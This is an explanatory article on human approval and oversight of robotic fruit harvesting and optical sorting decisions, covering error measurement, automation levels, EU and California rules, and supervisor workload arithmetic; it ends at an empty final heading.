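# Human approval of robotic harvesting and automated sorting decisions

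## Which decisions does a harvesting or sorting machine make, and where can a person step in?

A selective harvesting robot is a vehicle with one or more mechanical arms that finds individual fruit on a plant, judges which are ready, and detaches only those. Growers need this selectivity because fruit on the same plant ripens at different times. After the harvest, an optical sorter images produce on a conveyor and diverts each item by grade or defect. Both machines make decisions that people used to make by eye, and both get some of them wrong. The supervisor is the person who approves, cancels, corrects or audits those decisions, on site or remotely. The supervisor's ability to catch errors depends first on what the machine shows and whether anyone can still undo the result.

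### From the plant to the bin

*Towards Autonomous Selective Harvesting* (Rajendran S, Debnath and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps in robotic harvesting. A vision system detects ripe fruit and finds a picking point, and planning software moves the arm there. A tool at the end of the arm then grips the fruit, cuts, twists or pulls it free, and puts it in a container.

The machine first detects each fruit, marking it with a box or an outline and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The orange-picking system in *HarvestPoint-ACT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also marks where the gripper should close. It discards detections below a minimum confidence to keep leaves and background clutter off its list. It ranks the remaining fruit by how much foliage covers them and how far the arm must travel, picks one, and then repeats the detection because the branches may have moved. The team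 tested it on artificial oranges in a laboratory, so its 88% success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform in an orchard. The robot wastes an attempt if a leaf gets onto the list, and a supervisor who sees only the list cannot restore a fruit that is missing from it.

The machine next judges ripeness, as either a class or a number. The tomato detector in *YOLO26-RipeLoc Lite* (2026) has two classes, and it classified 6% of unripe tomatoes as ripe and 9% of ripe ones as unripe. The strawberry robot of Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots*, gives each berry a score from 0 to 1.1, and a later step in the software divides that scale into ripe and unripe. People shape this judgement before the robot reaches a field. Xia, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, labelled images of blueberries as immature,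 semi-mature or mature, then merged the middle class into the immature one because it made up only 1.9% of the labels and looked ambiguous. That seems sensible, but a supervisor watching the detector's output would not learn which berries were borderline.

When the robot is unsure whether a fruit is ripe, leaving it on the plant is sensible because picking an unripe fruit usually loses more value than missing a ripe one. An unripe fruit can't be put back, so picking it loses whatever value a few more days would have added. If the robot misses a ripe fruit, the next pass may collect it. Xia and colleagues point out that pickers of fresh-market blueberries already go through the same field repeatedly. The comparison changes on the last pass of the season, or when the next pass comes so late that the fruit has gone soft.

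Approving the target fruit also doesn't let a supervisor control how well the robot picks it. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports orchard trials in which a robot picked just over 51% of the fruit in its first season, 2016, and 56% in its third. The robot's hand sometimes hit neighbouring fruit, closed badly and flung the fruit away, or pulled so hard that the canopy shook and other kiwifruit fell. Xia and colleagues cite an apple robot whose success rate fell from 82.4% in a well-pruned orchard to 65.2% in a dense one, using the same detector.

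Robots often cannot detect whether a pick worked. Krueger, Rosette and Davidson (2026), in *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers*, fitted an apple gripper with several sensors and trained classifiers on the readings. In a real orchard, the classifiers recognised successful picks and impending failures with over 90% accuracy. Sun and colleagues put a small camera in the base of their strawberry gripper. After the gripper closes and before the arm snaps the fruit off, software classifies the grasp as a ripe berry, an unripe berry or empty, and the robot can abort. Software therefore makes the final decision about whether an unripe strawberry stays on the plant.

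Some machines make no decisions about individual fruit. The blueberry robot of Xia and colleagues closes two soft rolling bands around a whole cluster and pulls with a force that detaches ripe berries and leaves unripe ones attached. A supervisor could approve the cluster and the force setting, but not individual berries.

### On the sorting line

After harvest, the fruit goes to a sorter, in the field on some small farms and in a packing plant on larger ones. *Advancement in artificial intelligence for on-farm fruit sorting and transportation* (Zhou, Zahid and colleagues, 2023) reviews on-farm machines, which consist mainly of an imaging unit, a conveyor, a paddle that diverts the fruit and a device that fills the bins. Ordinary colour cameras measure size, colour and surface damage. Near-infrared sensors estimate internal qualities, such as sugar content or browning inside a mango. The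 machine assigns each fruit a measurement, a defect class or a grade, and the paddle sorts the fruit by that result.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Postharvest Fruit Grading Technologies and Equipment*, recommend a fixed order for these decisions: reject fruit with decay or other safety-related defects, sort the rest by appearance, refine the grades by internal quality, and finally assign fruit to local sale, long transport or storage. A sound fruit that the sorter rejects sells for less or not at all, and a decayed fruit that it passes may spoil others in the same box. Staff can recover either one until someone packs the box or empties the reject bin, so mistakes are easier to reverse on the sorting line than in the field, but only if someone notices them. A supervisor won't notice mistakes about internal defects by looking at the fruit, because the machine's sensors detect things that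 people can't see.

Sorters also tend to make more errors in use than in development. One low-cost system in the same review correctly classified 99.2% of apples and 98.6% of bananas in test images, but 96.7% and 93.8% of real samples online. The error rate rose about fourfold for both fruits.

### How to count the errors

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides terms for the mistakes that harvesting and sorting machines make. The target is the object to be found, which is a fruit ready to pick in harvesting and a defective item in sorting. A false alarm therefore means picking an unripe fruit in harvesting or rejecting a good one in sorting.

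| | Robot picks | Robot leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ripe (targets) | 36 hits | 4 misses |
| 60 unripe (non-targets) | 3 false alarms | 57 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 36/40, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 3/60, or 5%. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the robot can tell ripe from unripe, whatever its readiness to pick:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity in the strawberry example is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A robot that picked at random would score 0. The criterion is how much evidence the robot requires before it treats a fruit as a target. Someone could raise the criterion until the robot picks only 1% of the unripe fruit. If sensitivity stays the same and the evidence for ripe and unripe fruit follows bell curves of equal width, the hit rate falls to about 73%. In this row,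 the robot would then pick fewer than one unripe berry on average and leave 11 ripe ones unpicked instead of 4.

In a real machine the criterion is usually a threshold on the confidence score. Engineers judge thresholds by recall (the hit rate) and precision (the share of detections that are correct, which is 36 of 39 picks in the table, or 92%). The strawberry detector in *Robotic Arm-Based Spectral Sensing for Strawberry Positioning and Non-Destructive Sweetness Measurement* (2026) had its best balance of the two at a threshold of 0.772, and its precision reached 1.00 at 0.897. Its recall was 0.92 at the lowest threshold, so no threshold would have let it detect the remaining 8% or so of the strawberries.

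That "best balance" is a score called F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Picked fruit cannot be reattached, so a grower has no reason to weight them equally. The best threshold can also depend on which images the engineers use. For a detector of the hollows at the two ends of an apple, *CAppleNet* (2026) reports a best threshold of about 0.34 on one set of images and 0.15 on another. Someone still had to choose the second figure, though its exact value matters little because F1 hardly changes between 0.10 and 0.15 on that set.

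*Performance analysis of a human–robot collaborative target recognition system* (Oren, Bechar and Edan, 2011) modelled a person and a robot searching for targets together. It found that the system should focus on avoiding false alarms in some tasks and on detecting every target in others. Picking on an early harvesting pass looks like the first type of task, and removing mouldy fruit looks like the second.

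Prevalence is the share of examined items that are targets. In the table, the targets are ripe fruit and prevalence is 40%. For a supervisor, the targets are the machine's wrong decisions, and 3 of the robot's 39 picks are wrong, or 1 in 13. If the same robot moves to a row where 90% of the fruit is ripe, and its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, only about 1 pick in 160 is wrong. The supervisor is then searching for rare events.

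### Where a person can step in

In *Human‐robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, Bechar and Edan (2003) defined levels of collaboration to improve on the low detection rates and high false-alarm rates of harvesting robots. Agricultural research, much of it on melons, has since worked with four arrangements. In *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, Benos, Moysiadis and colleagues (2023) place these arrangements on a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. They use the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

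At level 1 the machine offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

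| Arrangement | Levels | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The person marks the targets alone | 1 | No fruit gets picked |
| The robot recommends, the person approves | 3–4 | The robot leaves the fruit |
| The robot marks, the person cancels errors and adds misses | 5–7 | The robot picks what it marked |
| The robot works alone | 10 | The robot picks what it marked |

The arrangements match the levels only loosely. Prior approval, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it, is the definition of level 5, yet the arrangement built on approval is placed at levels 3–4. That placement works if the robot only suggests a target and the person marks it, but if the arm moves once the person approves, the arrangement belongs at level 5. The third arrangement covers an even wider range. Level 6 is a true veto, where the machine acts unless a person cancels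 in time, whereas at level 7 the supervisor is told only after the fruit has been picked. A person can erase a wrong mark on a screen without doing any damage, so the third arrangement protects a real crop only if the arm waits between marking and picking.

The last column matters more than the level numbers. When a person must approve each pick, inattention leads to missed fruit, much of which can be picked on the next pass. Inattention under a veto lets the machine pick unripe fruit, which can't be undone. Prior approval takes more time, though, and Oren and colleagues found that the person's decision time strongly influences the whole system's performance.

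Neither arrangement looks practical for every item on a fast sorter. In their grading review, Hu and colleagues use four fruit a second, which is 14,400 an hour, as one benchmark of operational scale. People supervise such machines in other ways, some of which also suit robots in the field.

With referral, the machine sends a person only the cases it marks as uncertain or failed. The tomato detector in *YOLO26-RipeLoc Lite* found 126 ripe tomatoes, 90.5% of them with a confidence above 0.70, so referring the rest would have sent a supervisor about 12. This leaves far fewer cases to review, but the supervisor does not see the machine's high-confidence errors or the fruit it never detects. Gripper sensors like those Krueger and colleagues tested could add failed picks to the queue.

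An audit examines a sample of decisions after the machine has carried them out. It cannot save the sampled fruit, but it can find damage that no earlier check would show. For *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026), inspectors examined apples for bruises, punctures, lost stems and branch rub after a month in cold storage. They compared robot-picked apples with hand-picked ones, and with hand-picked ones that had been run through the machine's conveyors and bin filler. Punctures appeared in 6.5% of the hand-picked apples and 10.4% of the hand-picked apples run through the conveyors and bin filler. Without these comparisons, an auditor would have blamed the robot's arm for damage that occurred before or after it handled the fruit. Audits are also the only check on some internal qualities, because the conventional laboratory tests destroy the fruit.

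People mostly control a fast sorter by setting its thresholds, not by judging individual apples. Someone decides how large a blemish, or how low a sugar estimate, sends an apple to a lower grade, and the machine applies that criterion to everything that follows. A single adjustment can therefore correct or spoil thousands of decisions. Thresholds may also need to change over time. According to Hu and colleagues, the instruments that estimate sugar need recalibration for new conditions and new batches, so a cut-off that suited last week's fruit may misgrade this week's.

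All of these forms of supervision assume that the supervisor judges the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or overlook what it did not flag, instead of judging for oneself. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that is usually right. Vigilance decrement is the decline in detection the longer a person does a monotonous watching task. Referral shortens the watching but leaves the supervisor dependent on what the machine flags. A supervisor with a veto over a robot that errs once in 160 picks is highly susceptible to complacency and vigilance decrement.

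## What makes a human check meaningful, and does the law require one?

A harvesting robot can have an approve button without anyone really checking its decisions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way of reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. They had high-risk systems in mind, such as software that assesses university applications, where a mistake can harm someone's rights, whereas a wrongly picked strawberry mostly costs money. But they see no conflict between their conditions and other aims, such as accuracy, so the conditions should also apply to harvesting and sorting.

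### Testing a check on a farm

The supervisor first needs an action that makes a difference. Sterz and colleagues call an action that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option", and give a broken stop button as an example. The cancel button on a harvesting robot is a pseudo-option if the arm has usually detached the fruit by the time the supervisor can press it. On a sorting line, a supervisor who notices that the machine keeps rejecting sound apples may be able to pull a few off the belt, but can't prevent further mistakes without permission to change the threshold.

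The supervisor needs to know only what the machine is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. A supervisor who approves mangoes from a colour image doesn't know enough if the defect is browning inside the fruit. In the field, a strawberry may be red on the side facing the camera and still white behind, and a supervisor who sees only the robot's image has no more evidence than the robot had.

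Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Supervising a robot that makes one wrong pick in 160 looks similar. Telling the supervisor to concentrate harder is unlikely to help, because the job itself makes it hard to stay attentive.

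The supervisor also has to want to catch the errors. A manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite the best candidates may find that the two duties conflict, and Sterz and colleagues expect oversight to suffer as a result. A supervisor whose pay depends on the weight of fruit picked has a similar conflict, because every refusal slows the robot. Paperwork can also discourage staff from correcting errors, for example if a packing plant requires them to justify each apple they take back from the reject bin but not the apples they leave there.

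Enough time and a judgement independent of the machine's are two more conditions worth testing separately on a farm. Sterz and colleagues treat both as influences on the other four conditions. Time pressure can deprive people of knowledge and, if they have only a split second to intervene, of power too. Time is a useful first test because it is much easier to measure than self-control or intentions. A supervisor who had to approve every item on a fast sorter would fail this test regardless of skill.

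A check isn't independent if the screen labels a berry "ripe, 0.93" before the supervisor has looked at it. People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The strawberry robot got 3 of its 39 picks wrong. If a supervisor judging each berry independently would stop 80% of the wrong picks, 0.6 would get through on average. If the supervisor simply accepted the robot's answer half the time, only 40% would be stopped and 1.8 would get through. The supervisor responds to 39 proposals either way, so a log of responses wouldn't show which kind of check took place.

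Under the paper's definition, oversight that lacks any of the four original conditions is ineffective. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they leave words such as "sufficient" vague so that the definition fits different settings. The conditions can therefore help explain why a check fails, but they don't predict how many errors a working check will catch. Sterz and colleagues cite a review of 41 policy documents by Green, who argues that rules shouldn't rely on human overseers until there is evidence that people can do the job. This seems right for fruit as well, because a failed check costs wages and slows the machine without saving any of the crop.

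### Refinements since 2024

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) questions whether a person needs to take part in every decision. It distinguishes a person "in the loop", without whom no decision can be made, from a person "on the loop", who can intervene but doesn't take part in every decision. A supervisor who must give prior approval is in the loop, and one who has a veto is on it. The paper uses the term "human oversight" only for the second role, and argues that genuine monitoring can work better than perfunctory approval. This is plausible for sorting. Someone who carefully examines a sample of apples and can change the sorter's threshold probably prevents more bad grading than someone who taps "accept" thousands of times. The argument is less convincing for harvesting, because stepping in late doesn't save the fruit.

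*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to research on what makes work satisfying. People need to see that their contribution matters, master the system they oversee, and have some autonomy and a stimulating task. The paper suggests that a better job could also encourage better intentions, but that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. If a supervisor's pay depends on weight, the grower would have to change how the pay works to remove the conflict, because a more engaging screen wouldn't remove it.

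In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These findings concern feelings about responsibility, so they don't show how many errors either group could catch, but they suggest that a supervisor who has a choice in name only may feel detached from the result. The paper adds that limited knowledge and causal influence may matter less when oversight is meant to improve performance, as it usually is with fruit. The moral stakes are lower there, but a supervisor who can't recognise or stop a bad pick won't improve the robot's performance.

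### Does the EU AI Act apply to fruit?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so it is unlikely to cover ordinary decisions about which fruit to pick or reject. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article as requiring that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

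These duties cover power and knowledge fairly well. They address independence through the clause on automation bias, but they don't specify how much time the person should have for a decision, and they don't address pay or other conflicts of interest. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the automation bias clause into questions for checking compliance, such as whether the system offers several possible answers and whether more than one person oversees each case.

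Staying aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The share could be very different for people checking fruit, but the clinicians were trained and had a strong reason to get the answer right.

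A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through its use, if that use is among the sensitive ones listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification. The list doesn't include picking or grading fruit. The second is through EU product safety laws, if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that safety components include software whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not software used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or quality control.

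| What the software does | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| Grades apples by colour or size | No |
| Chooses which fruit the robot picks | No, unless a wrong choice could injure someone |
| Rejects decayed or contaminated fruit | Arguable, since a failure could endanger consumers |
| Stops the arm when a person comes near | Yes |

Software that rejects decayed fruit would still become high-risk only if the law required an outside assessment of the machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists the types of machinery that need special assessment procedures, and fruit sorters are not among them. The list also includes machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, which could cover the software that stops a harvesting robot's arm but not the software that judges ripeness.

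Even for safety software, the Omnibus removes most of the AI Act's direct effect by moving machinery to a group of products to which Article 14 does not directly apply. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must carry over the part of the Act that contains Article 14 and several duties, such as record-keeping and incident reporting. Article 26 is not included, so a farm may never have the duty to assign trained staff with authority to oversee its robot.

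The Omnibus also delays the duties for other high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027 only contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real. After that, any duty to provide a real human fallback for choosing fruit will probably still come mainly from contracts between growers, robot makers and buyers.

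### Rules that protect people from the machine

The Machinery Regulation does require a form of supervision, but its purpose is to prevent injuries. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and excludes tractors, though not machinery mounted on them. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery whose essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. A robot that waits for a person to approve each fruit could still count as autonomous if it can avoid hitting people without an operator's help.

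Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information from it remotely. The function must limit that person's commands to stopping the machine, starting it or moving it to a safe position. These commands work only when the person can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must warn the person of dangerous situations and must not run while the supervisory function is off. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry association CEMA, likewise describes the supervisor's role as monitoring the robot and being able to stop and restart it.

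This arrangement gives the person considerable knowledge and control, but only of the machine's movement. The person could stop a robot that was picking green strawberries, but couldn't use the supervisory function to tell it to skip a particular berry. A manufacturer that wanted to let the person approve or veto individual fruit would have to build a separate control.

The Regulation's ergonomic requirements come closer to the conditions for a meaningful check. Manufacturers must minimise operators' fatigue and stress, taking into account principles such as avoiding a "machine-determined work rate" and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". An approval screen that required an answer every second for a whole shift would fit badly with both. But these principles are meant to protect the operator's wellbeing, and a manufacturer could satisfy them by removing the human check.

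The international standard ISO 18497 also deals with safety. Its 2018 edition covers highly automated tractors, implements and self-propelled machines. California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, describes that edition as a performance-based standard in its evaluation of a petition about driverless farm equipment. Such a standard sets results for a design to achieve instead of prescribing particular parts. ISO replaced the 2018 edition in 2024 with a four-part standard that is still about the safety of the machinery, so a robot could meet it even if it picked only unripe fruit.

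California has a stricter rule about where a person must be, and federal regulations have no equivalent. Section 3441(b) of the state's workplace-safety regulations, as quoted by the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Cal/OSHA traces the rule to a tractor regulation from about 1960. A 1976 amendment provided for driving controls in an alternate location, and in 1977 the wording became "all self-propelled equipment". According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and injuries to workers who jumped off machines.

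On its face, the rule covers a harvesting robot that drives itself along a row. Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* reports that it has also kept farmers from using autonomous carts that carry trays of grapes or berries. Monarch Tractor, which makes tractors that can run without a driver, asked the state to change the rule and lost by one vote in 2022. Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied* adds that the company kept gathering data under a temporary experimental variance. In June 2025, Cal-OSHA Reporter (2025) found little consensus on a committee considering a revision. The rule appears to remain in force, since The Mendocino Voice still describes section 3441 as the code that requires an operator.

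The rule makes the operator at the controls of a harvesting robot responsible for the vehicle. If a grower also relies on that person to check the quality of what the robot picks, checking fruit would compete with watching for people in the robot's path.

### Rules on produce grades

It is unclear whether produce-grading rules require a person to check a machine's grade. Grade standards generally describe the produce, setting limits on defects and on how many items in a lot may exceed them. An official inspector who opens a sample of boxes is checking the lot, whether people or machines sorted it. That inspection wouldn't require a packing plant to have anyone approve the sorter's decisions. But rules differ between crops and countries, and a particular grading scheme or buyer's contract could require more.

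## Is there time to check each fruit, and when is the check worth its cost?

A supervisor with the authority and the evidence to stop a bad pick still needs time to do it. The number of people a check would occupy is a simple product:

people kept fully busy = decisions per second × share sent to a person × seconds per decision

Suppose 20 robots each pick a fruit every 6 seconds, and a person takes 7 seconds to check one (5 to decide and 2 to respond). Together the robots make 3.33 decisions a second, so checking every fruit would keep about 23 people fully busy. If the robots refer only 2% of their decisions to a person, the checking takes about 47% of one person's time.

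### How fast robots pick

Recent apple robots take about six seconds per picking attempt. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-arm robot tested in two Michigan orchards in autumn 2024. It took 5.97 seconds per attempt, compared with 8.29 seconds with a single arm. The team ran the arms at 60% of their maximum speed to avoid damaging the trees.

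The successor robot in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* ran at 95% of its capacity in Washington State in October 2025, and each arm took 7.53 seconds per cycle. If both arms stay busy, the robot makes an attempt about every 3.8 seconds, close to the 3.65 seconds it achieved indoors on simulated apple positions. Checking every fruit from twenty of these robots would take 37 people. The number of checkers needed rises in proportion to picking speed, unless people also learn to check faster.

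Speeds in other crops vary more. The cherry-tomato gripper in *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design* (2026) averaged 8.4 seconds per fruit, compared with 5.3 to 23 seconds for the other grippers in the paper's comparison. The orange-picking robot of Hu and colleagues took 21.5 seconds, counting only successful attempts on artificial fruit. The blueberry gripper of Xia and colleagues collected 32 berries a minute, or one every 1.9 seconds, once someone had aligned it with each cluster by hand.

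| Robot | Seconds per fruit or attempt | People needed to check every fruit from 20 robots | One person's time if the robots refer 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, 2024 season | 5.97 | 23 | 47% |
| Apples, 2025 season, both arms always busy | 3.77 | 37 | 74% |
| Cherry tomatoes | 8.4 | 17 | 33% |
| Artificial oranges | 21.5 | 7 | 13% |
| Blueberries, gripper aligned by hand | 1.9 | 75 | 149% |

Checking each blueberry makes no sense at this speed. Xia and colleagues also timed a human picker, who collected 55 berries a minute, 98% of them mature, compared with 90% for the gripper. At 1.1 seconds per berry, a person could pick the fruit faster than they could spend 7 seconds deciding whether a robot may pick it. The check could save labour only if a person approved a whole cluster at once.

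The workloads in the table are probably too high for a real working day, because they are based on cycle times, which leave out much of the day. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Arm Robot Task Planning for Fruit Harvesting Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers define cycle time differently, and some omit the time spent finding fruit or moving between them. In *OrchardBench* (2026), a simulated apple orchard, a 7.3-second cycle would allow about 8 fruit a minute, but each robot delivered 1.9 a minute because it spent much of its time searching, failing and recovering. Twenty robots at that rate would need 4.4 people to check the fruit they deliver, plus some time for failed attempts.

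However, a low daily average doesn't help much while the arms are picking. In the 2025 apple trials, a tractor pulled the robot from tree to tree, and the robot made 1,738 attempts over 195 stops, or about 9 per stop. Two busy arms make 9 attempts in about 34 seconds, but 9 checks take a minute. Requiring a single supervisor to approve each apple would therefore nearly double the picking time at every stop.

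A 2% referral rate also looks optimistic. One in five attempts failed in the 2025 trials, so 20 robots that referred every failure would occupy more than 7 people. Many failures don't need a person, though, because the robot can try again. In one of the 2024 orchards, 38 of the 260 apples the robot picked took two or more attempts. Referring doubtful fruit is a better use of the supervisor's time. The tomato detector described earlier had a confidence of 0.70 or less for 9.5% of the ripe tomatoes it found. If the 2025 apple robots referred the same share, 20 of them would still need between 3 and 4 people.

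### How many robots can one person serve?

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can serve. If a robot carries on working while the person checks, the arithmetic is:

fan-out = seconds per fruit ÷ (share sent to a person × seconds per check)

For the 2024 apple robot, this gives 0.85 robots per person when the person checks every fruit and 43 when the robot refers 2%.

If the 2024 robot stopped and waited for each approval, it would take 5.97 + 7, or about 13 seconds per fruit, and one person could serve 13/7, or about 1.9 robots. This fan-out is higher than 0.85 only because each robot would work at 46% of its former speed. Each fruit would still take 7 seconds of someone's time. A seller could truthfully quote the higher fan-out even though the robots would spend more than half their time waiting.

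Nobody could serve 43 robots in practice either. That figure assumes that the supervisor is busy every second, with a new case arriving exactly as the last one ends. Real cases arrive irregularly. Several may come together and have to wait, and the supervisor can't use an earlier quiet spell to check cases that don't exist yet. For cases that arrive at random and vary in difficulty, queueing theory gives a standard formula for the average wait:

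average wait = seconds per check × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

Each case waits about 6 seconds for a supervisor who is busy 47% of the time. The wait rises to 20 seconds at 74%, about a minute at 90%, and more than two minutes at 95%. If every check took exactly 7 seconds, the waits would halve, but they would still grow without limit as the supervisor's busy time approached 100%.

Orchard robots may also need human help in clusters rather than at random times. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 130 videos from their trials and linked 101 failures at least partly to camera exposure, which goes wrong when the sun shines into the lens or reflects off the apples. A low sun would affect every robot facing the same way, so a whole fleet might need help at once.

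The effect of a delay depends on the form of supervision. Under prior approval, the arm stands idle or moves to another fruit, whereas under a veto it picks the fruit when the time limit runs out. If the supervisor is busy 74% of the time and has 10 seconds to cancel, about half the cases will pass the limit before the supervisor has looked at them, though they will still count on paper as having had human oversight.

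A second supervisor sharing the queue would cut the average wait from 20 seconds to about 1 second. Each supervisor would then be idle more than 60% of the time, so the grower has to pay for idle time to get timely checks. The supervisors could do other light work in the gaps, as long as they can drop it immediately.

### Sorting lines

Optical sorters leave even less time. The grading review by Hu and colleagues describes research machines that handle 4 apples a second, more than 9 apples a second in three channels, and 20 fresh jujubes (small date-like fruit) a second. At 7 seconds a check, these machines would need 28, at least 63 and 140 people to check every fruit. People on ordinary inspection belts judge produce faster than this, but even at one second per fruit, the machines would need 4, at least 9 and 20 people. Commercial sorters may well be faster than these research machines,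 and would then need more people.

Referring 2% of the fruit to people would take 56% of one person's time on the slowest of these machines and would need 2.8 people on the fastest. But the conveyor keeps moving while they check. The jujube machine took 50 milliseconds to process an image and 40 milliseconds to divert the fruit. To give a person 7 seconds before the diversion, it would need space for 140 fruit between the camera and the diverter.

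A side lane for doubtful fruit solves this problem, because the fruit can wait there without stopping the machine, and a delay of a few minutes does it little harm. The lane still fills up if the supervisor is too slow. A machine that handles 9 apples a second and refers 2% of them sends 648 an hour to the side lane, and a person who needs 7 seconds to check each apple clears 514 an hour. The pile grows by 134 apples an hour until someone helps, slows the conveyor or stops checking properly.

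Slowing the conveyor may be the cheapest of these options, because speed also causes errors. One machine in the review graded 94% of 900 apples correctly at 4 apples a second. Running the conveyor 25% faster reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points because of motion blur. If throughput also rose by 25%, to 5 apples a second, the errors people had to find would more than double, from 0.24 to 0.52 a second.

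### What is a check worth?

Even when there is time for a check, it may cost more than it saves. A check of the robot's picks pays only if:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > seconds per check × wage per second

The strawberry robot got 3 of its 39 picks wrong. Suppose a supervisor who earns $20 an hour checks every pick and stops 80% of the wrong ones, each of which would lose the grower 30 cents. Each check then saves 1.8 cents on average but costs 3.9 cents of the supervisor's time. The grower would do better to let the robot pick unchecked, or to have it refer to the supervisor only a small group of picks in which errors are much more common.

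This test is too simple in two respects. A supervisor may refuse good fruit, which adds a cost, and may also spot ripe fruit that the robot overlooked, which adds a benefit. Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human–Robot Collaboration*, built a model that includes both. They used it to compare the four arrangements described earlier, from a person who marks every target alone to a robot that works alone. Each arrangement gets a score:

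value = hits − misses − false alarms + correct rejections − operating cost

Each kind of outcome has its own weight. For instance, a grower who hates picking unripe fruit gives false alarms a large weight. The operating cost is an hourly charge for the time the task takes plus a charge for each object the robot acts on.

When a person and a robot work together, a ripe fruit can end up in the bin in two ways. The robot marks it and the person agrees, or the robot misses it and the person adds it:

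joint hit rate = (robot's hit rate × share of right marks the person confirms) + (robot's miss rate × share of misses the person finds)

The joint false-alarm rate is calculated the same way, using the share of wrong marks that the person approves and the share of unmarked unripe fruit that the person wrongly marks.

The robot and the person each have their own sensitivity. The person also has two criteria, a lenient one for objects the robot has marked and a strict one for the rest. This is sensible because most marked objects are ripe and most unmarked ones are not. If the robot is reasonably accurate, a supervisor who ignored its marks completely would make more mistakes.

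Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion. It expresses the criterion as β, which is how many times likelier the evidence must be for a ripe fruit than for an unripe one before the fruit counts as a target:

β = (non-targets ÷ targets) × (V_CR − V_FA) ÷ (V_H − V_M)

Here V is the value of a correct rejection, false alarm, hit or miss. Oren and colleagues use this formula in their extension of the model, where the penalties for false alarms and misses must be negative numbers, although the value equation above subtracts them as positive ones. If every outcome has a weight of 50, the correct calculation is (50 + 50) ÷ (50 + 50), or 1. Entering the penalties as +50 gives 0 ÷ 0.

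With equal weights and half the fruit ripe, β is 1, so the robot should pick whatever looks more likely to be ripe than unripe. If only 10% of the fruit is ripe, β rises to 9 and the robot should be much stricter. Doubling every weight leaves the best criterion unchanged, because the weights affect the formula only through the ratio between the two differences in value. Oren and colleagues found that such a ratio generalises the whole objective function and makes it easier to analyse. The size of the weights still matters when deciding whether to employ a supervisor, because the supervisor's wages stay the same when the weights double.

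### What the simulations found

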